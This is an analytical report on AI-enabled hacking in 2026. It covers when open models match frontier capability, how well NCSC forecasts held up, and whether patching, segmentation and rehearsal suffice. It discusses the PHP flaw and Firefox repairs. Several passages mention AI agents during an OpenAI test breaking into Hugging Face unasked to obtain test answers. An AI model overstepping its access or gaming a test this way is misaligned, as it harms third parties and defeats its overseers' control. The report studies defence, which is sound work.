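The period 4 to 7 months after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April runs from 7 August to 7 November. The FBI says the misuse of ARTEX began in August. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, the month in which the NCSC says attacks began to rise. It looks as if open models caught up with Mythos Preview within that period and attackers began using them immediately.

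The attacks did not require anything like Mythos Preview, which weakens this explanation. Older models can easily try default passwords, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during a test in January. Attackers mostly chose cheap models rather than the leading open-weight ones. The release of ARTEX in July explains the timing at least as well, because it gave criminals a free harness that made cheap models useful, and the first known attacks followed within weeks.

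The match could also easily have happened by chance, because the window is three months wide and almost any rise that an agency noticed in the autumn would have fallen inside it. Victims may have become better at recognising automated attacks, which would increase reports even if the number of attacks stayed the same. AISI had also said that its lag could not be used to predict when open models would match the models of April.

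Attackers' records could help separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Shivam reports that researchers at the security firm Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations. If attacks in such records succeeded about as often with a model from early 2026 as with GLM-5.3, the harness would be the likelier cause of the rise. If they succeeded much more often with the newer models, the lag that AISI measured would matter much more.

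The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, gives January to April 2027. This is consistent with the view of Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who expects that open-weight models will probably reach a similar level during 2027. The calculation has the same weakness as the one for April, because it assumes that open models will catch up after a large jump as quickly as they did after smaller ones.

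## British forecasts since 2024, checked against events

The NCSC has been publishing forecasts about AI and hacking since January 2024, and some have already passed their deadlines, though nobody can check Peter Haigh's forecast about open-weight models until 2027 is over. The most careful forecasts are in three formal assessments by the NCSC's team of analysts, NCSC Assessment. The analysts state how likely they think each event is, using words with fixed meanings.

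### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts share a scale called the probability yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for their work.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
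| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. A hospital board that hears of a "realistic possibility" may think the analysts expect the event, when they think it slightly more likely not to happen. About three in ten "unlikely" events can also be expected to happen.

Readers can use the yardstick to check forecasts, at least when there are many of them. If analysts call an event "unlikely" before 2025, a reader can record whether it happened by then. If seven out of ten "unlikely" events happened, the analysts are probably bad at judging odds.

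Later events can't show that "we must act now" was wrong, because it doesn't predict a specific event. If criminals steal a clinic's records next year, the agency can say that the clinic should have acted, and if they don't, it can say that the clinic acted in time. The warning may still be excellent advice.

### The main judgements

The table gives the main judgements from the three assessments. The 2026 rows rely on the NCSC's annual report and its chief executive's speeches, which presented the conclusions to the public.

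| Date | Judgement | Probability | Deadline | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 2024 | More advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | 25–35% | End of 2024 | No clear public case from 2024 | Did not happen, as far as anyone knows |
| Jan 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | January 2026 | Serious incidents doubled; officials gave other causes | Impossible to tell |
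| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws "highly likely" to be the most significant AI development | 80–90% | 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview and its successors | Right so far |
| May 2025 | AI "highly likely" to improve existing techniques, not create new threats | 80–90% | 2027 | NCSC saw no new class of attack | Right so far, by its own account |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | 25–35% | Start or end of 2027 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face unasked | Wrong about capability; open for hostile actors |
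| May 2025 | AI will "almost certainly" shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | 95–100% | 2027 | Agencies say so, without figures | Probably right |
| May 2025 | "Realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable, if defences lag | 40–50% | 2027 | No agreed measure | Open |
| May 2025 | "Technical surprise is likely" | 55–75% | None | Several surprises | Right, but hard to get wrong |
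| June 2026 | Attackers "highly likely" to use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology | 80–90% | 2028 | Too early | Open |
| Nov 2026 | AI-powered malware "highly likely" in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | 80–90% | 2028 | Too early | Open |

### January 2024: right about the date, partly wrong about the reason

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the two years after its publication. The analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people, for example by writing phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. They expected less help with the technical parts of an attack. Even for the most capable states, they saw only a "realistic possibility" that AI would improve malware and exploits, and they expected minimal help in moving through a network after a break-in.

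The British forecast that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 has held up. The espionage campaign in which AI reportedly did most of the work came to light in November 2025. The forecast is loosely worded, though, because the analysts gave advanced malware as an example of an advanced use without saying what would make malware advanced. A government that had built such malware in 2024 would also have kept it secret.

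The reasoning behind the forecast has proved less accurate. The analysts thought that sophisticated attacks would require high-quality training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. They wrote that AI could produce malware that evades security filters, but only if somebody trained it on good exploit data. In the attacks that later became public, most attackers used models that somebody else had trained. The espionage group used Anthropic's programming agent, and ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models. Training still has some value to attackers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have retrained open-source models for their own intelligence needs, although they started from finished models.

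The NCSC acknowledged a realistic possibility that data and expertise would become less important as better models spread. But readers who followed its main argument in 2024 would have watched for criminals collecting exploit data, when it was more useful to watch for the next release from an AI company.

The analysts also assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. They warned that such a breakthrough could have serious consequences for malware and zero-day exploits, which is close to what Anthropic announced in April 2026, three months after the period ended. The assumption seems to have held, so the forecasts can still be judged. The glossary's example of transformative AI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and nothing released by January 2026 clearly fits that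 description.

But the assumption applied only to a sudden leap, not to fast, steady progress. At the pace Lyptus Research measured, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can manage grows about 18-fold in two years without any single breakthrough.

### More attacks, but because of AI?

The 2024 forecast that sounds safest is hard to check because it treats a rise in attacks as evidence that AI caused it. The analysts said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, and that such increases "will indicate" that attackers had learned to use AI effectively.

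The number of serious incidents is a poor measure of how well attackers use AI. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the number the year before. Officials attributed the rise to Britain's growing dependence on digital systems and a sharp increase in ransomware, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). The following year, the number fell to 80. If these counts reflected how well attackers use AI, attackers would have had to become much better at it and then much worse.

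AI may still have contributed to the earlier rise, because ransomware gangs were already using it for phishing and coding. The NCSC (2024) said in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, something it had forecast less than a year earlier. But the incident totals can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

### May 2025: a good call on software flaws

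Sixteen months after its first assessment, the NCSC had changed its view of what mattered most, and now expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits. This was its best forecast, made eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when an agency could still reasonably have concentrated on phishing.

The analysts also came close to predicting ARTEX. They expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial AI tools for penetration testing, and to rent out the results to novices. The main difference is that ARTEX is free.

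The forecast that AI would improve old techniques instead of creating new threats has also held up, at least by the NCSC's own account. TechUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the centre had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. According to ITPro, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in familiar ways, through public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. However, the NCSC is assessing its own forecast, and "new class" is a loose standard. A cheap, persistent attack that uses only old techniques may still be a new problem for a clinic.

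The analysts wrote that the time attackers need to exploit a newly disclosed flaw had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. British and Australian officials now talk of hours in some cases, which fits the forecast, but the measurements needed to check it are missing. The analysts also didn't say which flaws they were counting, or whether they meant the typical time or the fastest. The forecast would be true whether the time fell from five days to four and a half or to five hours, though only the larger fall would force a hospital to change how it works.

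### What counts as a fully automated, advanced attack?

The most important judgement of 2025 was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". Whether it has failed depends on which of those conditions an attack must meet to count against it.

| Event | No person directing the steps | Whole attack | Advanced methods | Hostile actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | Mostly | Disputed | Yes |
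| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including zero-days | No |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | Mostly | In some cases | Mostly not | Yes |
| AISI's Zero Energy test, December 2026 | Yes | No, it began inside the network | Yes | No, a simulation |

No event in the table has a yes in every column. But the sentence about fully automated attacks doesn't mention hostile actors, and the Hugging Face break-in fits its description if that condition is dropped. The NCSC could reasonably reply that the whole assessment is about people who intend harm, not accidents during a company's test. In the next sentence, though, the analysts wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". That is a claim about what the technology requires, with no probability attached, and no skilled attacker was guiding the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

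The judgement can therefore fairly be called wrong about what AI could do by 2027, but its forecast of what hostile actors would do with AI is still open. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year, in which case the forecast has almost expired, or until the end. The difference matters because Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

The analysts warned that "Technical surprise is likely". The warning was sensible because the assessment could age quickly, and AI agents breaking into a company to get the answers to a test would have surprised most people. But the analysts didn't define a surprise, and some surprise was to be expected in this field within two years, so the forecast was hard to get wrong.

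### Scoring an "unlikely" event

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. The middle of the range for "unlikely" is 30%, so an "unlikely" forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

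The NCSC scores 0.09 for saying that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. If the Hugging Face break-in counts as a fully automated attack, the NCSC scores 0.49 for the 2025 forecast, and the average of the two is 0.29, slightly worse than answering 50% both times. If the break-in doesn't count and nothing else happens before the deadline, the average is 0.09, a good score. The difference between these averages depends almost entirely on how a reader interprets one sentence.

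Even the 0.49 wouldn't show that the analysts had misjudged the odds. If they made ten independent forecasts at 30% and the odds were exactly right each time, the chance of at least one of the ten events happening would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If an analyst's "unlikely" events never happened, the analyst would be using the word wrongly. Six or more of the ten would happen only about 5% of the time, so that many would be a reason for concern.

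The NCSC's forecasts aren't independent, however. If AI improves faster than the analysts expect, several forecasts will be wrong together, so six misses might all result from one mistake. The scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In 2025 the analysts gave only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Counted as 2.5%, that forecast will get a near-perfect score of less than 0.001 if some people still lack access by then, but hardly anybody would have predicted otherwise.

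The score also penalises cautious forecasts less when they turn out wrong. If the analysts had called fully automated attacks a "remote chance" instead of "unlikely", their penalty for the Hugging Face break-in would have been about 0.95 instead of 0.49.

### November 2026: ransomware by 2028

On 3 November the NCSC published its annual report, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, together with its third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). The annual report's main forecast was that AI-powered malware was highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is malware that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays.

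This forecast is easier to test than the June statement's "months" because it gives a kind of attack, a kind of target, a date and a probability. At 85%, the middle of the range, the NCSC's Brier score will be about 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't (lower is better).

But it will be hard to agree on whether the forecast has come true unless the NCSC defines "AI-powered malware". The phrase could mean malware that queries an AI model while it runs and changes its behaviour, which would be fairly new, or ordinary malware that a criminal wrote with an AI assistant. Under the second definition, such an attack may well have happened before the forecast came out, since the NCSC said in January 2024 that ransomware gangs were already using AI for coding.

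Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* lists food, energy, transport and healthcare among the possible targets. In October hackers had changed the refrigeration settings in French supermarkets, pushing some units above 50°C. A similar attack in Britain would fit the whole forecast only if it also involved a ransom demand and malware that could be shown to be AI-powered.

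The other forecast for 2028 is that Russia and China will use AI routinely in their cyber operations. Eastern Eye gives the probability as both "likely" and "highly likely" in the same article. The word "routinely" matters because the NCSC had already said in October 2025 that hackers linked to both countries were using language models. TechUK's *NCSC Annual Review* instead says that states "will be able to use AI" by 2028, which they could already do before the forecast was made.

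### How "highly likely" became "will"

The yardstick's terms help only if they reach the reader, and often they didn't. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), omits the probability, changes "a ransomware attack" to "attacks", and changes "by 2028" to within two years of November 2026. If "by 2028" means before that year begins, the forecast covered only 14 months. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters story, kept "highly likely" in the text, but its title, like the NCSC's, gave no probability and said "within two years".

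Something similar had happened in 2025. The analysts wrote that there was "a risk" that AI developers would put fast releases ahead of security, but gave no probability. *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the NCSC's press release about the same assessment, said that developers "will almost certainly" put speed first, which on the yardstick means a probability of at least 95%. Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the assessment, said outright that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks, Tech Monitor reported.

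One account also weakened a forecast. In June, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told an audience at the think tank RUSI that it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in the old technology of Britain's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. RUSI's own account, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, used "likely" instead. The difference is small in everyday English, but on the yardstick it lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%.

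### What Horne told the public

Horne's tone became more urgent during the year. In April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, he told the NCSC's annual conference that Britain faced a "perfect storm" of fast-changing technology and hostile states. He said that, "as we have seen in the media in recent days", frontier AI was rapidly enabling people to discover and exploit existing flaws at scale. But he also said that AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*. He said the number of serious incidents was fairly steady.

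In November he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick and could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance. Both would justify some concern, but they would justify different levels of spending.

It's also unclear which number would have to rise, and by how much. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. The number of nationally significant cases had more than doubled the year before, to 204. An unprecedented rise might therefore mean a larger percentage increase than that, to well over 160 cases, or it might mean a total above 204. A rise to 190 would meet only the first standard.

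In April the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and Horne said the rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Four a week for those six months would be about 100 incidents, more than the 80 in the annual report for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed what it counts as nationally significant, or the April rate may have been an average that reached back into the previous year. Checking Horne's forecast requires knowing which, because a change in definition could hide a rise or make one appear where there was none.

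### Do the speeches and the assessments agree?

Horne's account of how AI helps attackers is much the same as the one the analysts have given since 2024. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he says the rise would come from old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long, and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He also sometimes used the analysts' vocabulary, saying that China "highly likely" has the intent to use AI against British infrastructure.

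The analysts wrote about 2027 and 2028, while Horne spoke of the coming months. They can both be right, since ordinary incidents could increase well before an AI-powered attack on a power station. Horne may also have had newer information than the annual figures, which stop at the end of August. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks after his speech supports his warning, though without figures nobody can say whether the rise was unprecedented.

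Cynthia Overby, of the software company Rocket Software, said in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026) that the warning sounded alarming but would surprise nobody close to the field. Her company sells to organisations that worry about security, so she has little reason to understate the danger.

### Understated or overstated?

When the NCSC's formal assessments were wrong about the technology, they mostly understated it. In 2024 the analysts thought serious use of AI would need special training data, and in 2025 they thought skilled people would have to stay involved. They also expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Within 18 months, a test at OpenAI had accidentally produced an advanced intrusion. The analysts' errors were modest, because they said "unlikely" where others might have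 said "impossible", and they changed their view of software flaws before events forced them to.

The clearest overstatements are in the press releases, which presented a risk as a near certainty and a probability as a fact. Horne's "unprecedented rise" may turn out to be another overstatement or the NCSC's most accurate warning of the year.

This comparison is biased, though, because errors are easier to detect in forecasts that understate the threat. A single fully automated attack would count against a forecast that such attacks are unlikely. A forecast that AI will almost certainly increase the volume of attacks could be wrong for years unnoticed, since no agency publishes a count of attacks that used AI. The ransomware forecast for 2028 could also go unchecked if investigators can't tell whether a model wrote the malware.

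## Whether the recommended security measures are enough

Nearly all the warnings assume that AI speeds up known kinds of attack, so known security measures still work if organisations apply them faster. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) calls these basic measures the "most effective defence" its departments have.

The recommended measures can stop working even if the kinds of attack stay the same. For example, a patch protects a hospital only if staff install it before attackers have an exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may now develop exploits within hours. The hospital would then have to patch within hours too, or rely on another defence.

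### How each measure would interrupt an attack

A criminal might tell an AI agent to steal records from any clinic it can get into. The agent would look for clinics with computers exposed to the internet, try to exploit published flaws and guess common passwords, then take over one computer and use it to reach others.

| Measure | What it does against the agent | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
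| Take systems off the internet | The agent can't reach the X-ray server from outside | Patients need the booking page |
| Install patches faster | The published flaw in the web server no longer works | Zero-days, old products and the clinic's own mistakes have no patch |
| Separate the network | An agent on the web server can't reach the payroll system | The website needs some path to patient records |
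| Restrict logins and permissions | A stolen password isn't enough, or opens very little | The agent may take over a session in which someone has already logged in |
| Rehearse recovery | Staff shut the agent out, restore backups and work on paper meanwhile | Nobody can take back stolen records |

Patching works only if the defender is faster than the attacker, but most of the other measures don't depend on speed. If the clinic disconnects its X-ray server from the internet, an outside agent can't reach it, however fast the agent is. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls reducing exposure one of the most effective steps, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and operational technology. The clinic first has to find out which of its systems are online.

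AI makes mistakes in the recommended security measures more dangerous. A human intruder might overlook one forgotten connection between a clinic's website and its payroll system, but an AI agent that costs a dollar to run can test every connection. The clinic therefore has to separate its networks completely, even if that takes longer.

*Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the British NCSC's director of operations, considers rehearsal the most useful single step. When an attack takes hours, staff have no time to work out who may switch off the booking system. Sam Thornton, of the security company Bridewell, told ITPro that organisations should decide this beforehand and check that they can restore their backups. New Zealand's guidance is to assume that attackers will get in, partly because zero-days are hard to prevent, which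 implies that faster patching won't be enough.

### The evidence for familiar measures

The best support for the premise is the British NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in familiar ways. But known measures would not necessarily have stopped all of these, because an attacker who uses a zero-day against a public website also comes in by a familiar route.

CPO Magazine reports that the NCSC's 2025 review linked 29 incidents to just three vulnerabilities, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft. Attackers were already using each flaw before the supplier released a fix, so prompt patching could have protected only the organisations attacked after the fix was available.

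The evidence for controlling logins is somewhat better. New Zealand's NCSC said that multi-factor authentication, limits on who has full access, and protection of the network's edges "could have helped" against the significant incidents of early 2026. In the British government's survey of security breaches, phishing was the most common attack and hit 38% of businesses, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Patching does little when an employee types a password into a fake login page, but requiring a second proof of identity often prevents the attacker from using that password.

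The laboratory evidence for separating networks weakened during the year. ASD had noted that Claude Mythos Preview often got stuck at the boundaries between networks, but two OpenAI models later got through AISI's separated network on every completed run.

The NCSC could test the premise by comparing how many AI-assisted break-ins have occurred since September at organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate and at similar organisations without it. Certified organisations probably have more money and better staff, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

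### More flaws than people can repair

Some of the biggest technology suppliers and open-source projects now report a combined total of about 600 critical flaws a month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). OpenAI says that finding flaws used to be the bottleneck and that defenders are now "overwhelmed" by how many there are. OpenAI sells tools for this problem, but the people who repair the flaws face it too.

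In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme to help open-source projects find and fix flaws. In its first week, engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The maintainers, many already short of time, still had to separate real flaws from convincing false alarms.

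The number of flaws overstates the danger, because attackers ignore most of them. UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* reports that Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber security coordinator, says attackers have historically exploited 5–6% of known flaws and that this share shows no sign of rising. If the same share applied to the critical flaws in Epoch's count, attackers would use 30 to 36 of the 600 each month, compared with one or two when the total was a couple of dozen. A hospital could make 36 urgent repairs far more easily than 600, but it has to guess which flaws attackers will use.

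Thornton advises organisations to set priorities by how exposed a system is, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and how important the service is. This saves a lot of work, but evidence of exploitation may come too late. Daniel says that attackers now add a flaw to their tools within hours or days of a technical demonstration, down from one or two months.

Small organisations have the fewest staff to carry out the recommended measures. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its tools for providers of critical services with few security resources, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站*. A water company with one part-time technician could use these tools to find more flaws, but the technician would still have to confirm them and arrange the repairs. The company may therefore need a second technician more than it needs a better model.

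### "Patch every day" in a hospital or a water utility

Patching every day, as ASD advised in April, takes a lot of work in a large system. Before installing a patch, staff have to find the affected servers, check that the new version works with the existing applications and test the services that depend on them, as Világgazdaság's *Ezért állt le fél Magyarország és a kormányzati oldalak* (2026) explains. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, so a hospital that patches on all 365 days needs at least two people even if one can handle each day's work.

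A faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals postponed surgeries. CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers automatically and almost all at once.

Suppose a hospital installs ten updates a day and one in 500 would break something important. (These numbers are invented.) If it installs everything untested, it will have a serious failure about every 50 days. If it first tests each update for a day on a few less important computers and catches nine out of ten bad ones, it will have a serious failure about every 500 days, but most of its computers will stay exposed for an extra day.

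Epic IT's *Patching at machine speed* recommends this kind of staged installation. The company sells patching services, but the reasoning is sound for ordinary office computers. A day may be too long to wait, however, to fix a flaw that attackers are already using on the hospital's public website.

A water utility can treat its office computers in the same way, but not the computers that control its pumps. Restarting one of those for an update may mean stopping a pump or running it by hand, and the supplier may have to approve the update first. The utility would do better to patch its internet-facing systems within hours and leave the pump controllers, on a well-separated network, for planned maintenance. ASD's August advice to set deadlines by risk allows this, but "patch every day" doesn't if taken literally.

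Some systems will never get a patch because their suppliers no longer support them, and ASD tells organisations to remove or replace such software. However, 59% of Australian federal agencies say legacy technology prevents them from implementing essential security controls, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. They mainly blame a lack of dedicated funding and workable replacements, which warnings don't provide.

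Chichester said, "We can't patch everything." A hospital that can't yet replace an old scanner can let it send images to one server and block every other connection. An agent that took over the scanner would then have only that server to attack next. Thornton recommends this kind of separation, along with monitoring for unusual activity.

### Firefox: 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best example of what AI can do for a software supplier. Its developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in one release. Two releases later, they used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

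Mozilla argues that this favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, while Mozilla had to protect all its code. If a model can find flaws without that much work, the supplier can find and remove them too. Mozilla saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It concludes that "The defects are finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all.

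The 271 repairs aren't enough to establish that conclusion, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Developers also keep adding code, and Mozilla itself warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand. But the argument can hold even if some flaws remain, as long as they become so rare that attackers have to spend much more to find one.

Firefox has advantages that most software lacks. Its developers worked around the clock, and Mozilla says other teams may have to put this work ahead of everything else. Most copies of the browser then update themselves. A small firm that writes a clinic's booking software may have three programmers, and the clinic may not install its updates for a year.

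The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, shares some of Mozilla's optimism. He expects immediate risks but says the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use AI to repair their products, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reported that his chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates to clear a backlog of old technical problems. Mozilla's 271 repairs benefit Firefox users, but if a hospital's software needed that many, each repair would also be a change that could break something.

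### PHP: a worldwide rush to patch

In October, millions of separate operators needed a fix for a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind just under 70% of websites whose language is known. If PHP runs out of memory while handling a visitor's request, it can leave incomplete data behind and later treat that data as valid. An attacker who exploits this can run code on the server without logging in.

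The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since at least 2024. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the foundation later called the delay a structural failure involving its decision process and a lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). Experts had also judged the flaw too hard to exploit.

On 30 July researchers at Calif, a small security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's models at the foundation's request. They found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The security company Wiz independently found that flaw and a second one. The repairs took two months because they required major changes to PHP's core.

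The foundation planned to release the patches on 22 October but brought the release forward by a day after Calif accidentally published a video of an exploit on 20 October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. Security agencies told operators to patch immediately or disconnect. Britain took 32 government services offline, and many Dutch hospitals shut down their websites, according to The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). A hospital can manage without its website for a day, but it could not do so every month, or go a day without its patient records.

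Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had blocks in place about nine hours before the announcement. Its chief executive reported tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. By 24 October the foundation said it knew of no successful attack, though a quiet break-in can take months to discover. Amazon had said that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw, but it may have meant attempts.

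As far as anyone knows, the old measures worked. But the defenders had two months' notice and help from some of the world's largest technology companies, and they still had to shut down public services. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official fix. The developers also found a related flaw in the fully patched versions and left the fix for the next regular release, though Cloudflare said its filters blocked the known attempts to exploit it.

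Tom's Hardware notes that this may not count as a success for AI, because without AI perhaps nobody could have exploited the flaw. A Wiz researcher similarly said that no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". But criminals can use AI models too, and Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Leaving the flaw alone would have been safe only if no attacker ever tried the same thing. However, Calif built the exploit with an unreleased model, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*, so the defenders probably had some lead.

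OpenAI has since proposed a procedure for such flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix, then warn selected suppliers and hosting companies, bring in governments, tell a wider group shortly before release, and help operators install the patch. Early notice lets suppliers prepare, but every new recipient could leak the flaw. If 200 organisations each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that none did would be only about 37% (0.995²⁰⁰).

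Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks repairing PHP was too slow and manual a process for the number of flaws he expects, and suggested that governments might have to fix vulnerabilities on other people's servers. That would help a clinic with no technician, but an official who had never seen the clinic's software could break its booking system, and nobody there could repair it.

### Do defenders need AI, and which AI?

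Australian officials have taken two positions that seem to conflict. The Department of Home Affairs wrote that government bodies don't need the most advanced models "to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Stephanie Crowe, who runs the cyber security centre at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), said of technologies such as AI that "we all need to use them to defend our networks", iTnews reports. ASD took both positions in its note on harnesses.

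The two statements are compatible, because an organisation can use AI without using the best model. They also apply differently to organisations that write software and those that only use it. Mozilla needs a model that finds as many flaws as an attacker's model would, since any flaw it misses puts every Firefox user at risk. A clinic gains little from searching Firefox for flaws because it can't repair the browser, but it might use an ordinary AI tool to list its exposed systems or sort security alerts.

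The clinic can therefore do without the best model only if its suppliers use it or one nearly as good. Home Affairs is right about departments that buy all their software from such suppliers. A tax office that writes its own software is in the same position as Mozilla, because no outside supplier will check its code. Chichester said that the British government was already using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

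The positions do conflict when an organisation has money for only one thing. The basics should then come first, as Toby Murray argued. ASD's guidance to departments also warns that a poorly installed AI system can add risks. New Zealand's guidance recommends running AI tools in a test environment with few permissions, and checking whether they send confidential code to the AI company.

Most organisations can benefit from AI without choosing a model themselves. In April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised them to ask suppliers how they use AI to find and patch flaws. A clinic, for example, can ask this of the firm that wrote its booking page, along with how soon the firm sends out fixes.

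## What warnings change

The agencies assume that a public warning gets leaders to act, but they have published almost no evidence on whether it does. They count the advice they publish, the calls they answer and the incidents they handle. Nobody appears to have published a survey of boards or a measurement of how fast organisations install patches that compares the months before April 2026 with the months after the June statement.

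The available evidence consists of records from regulators and ministers, who often explained their actions in 2026, and older experiments on notifications. The experiments have control groups, which the public warnings of 2026 lack.

### Five ways a warning could help

| How the warning would work | What would show it | Evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations make repairs | Exposed flaws disappear faster among those who got the warning | None known for the general warnings |
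| Security staff get more money | Board papers that cite the warning and approve spending | Australian regulators report more interest from boards |
| Directors and courts expect more care | A judgment or penalty that relies on the warning | None known |
| Regulators and ministers act | Rules or spending that cite the warning or repeat its wording | Clear for one Australian letter, weaker for British spending |
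| Suppliers and AI developers change their products | Safer products, and documents that explain the change | Hard to separate from the effect of laws, customers and incidents |

Suppose the clinic's technician has spent two years asking for money to replace the server behind the booking page. The director reads the Five Eyes statement in June and approves the purchase, and the new server is running by September. The statement may have prompted the purchase, but the director had also seen headlines about Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the old server might have broken down by the autumn anyway. To find out whether the statement made the difference, a researcher would need similar clinics whose directors had not heard the warning, and there are none because the agencies addressed it to everybody.

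An agency could get around this by sending letters in stages. If ASD wrote to half the country's clinics in March and the other half in April, and scanned all their websites from outside throughout, any difference between the two halves during March would be the effect of the letter.

### The Australian regulators' letters

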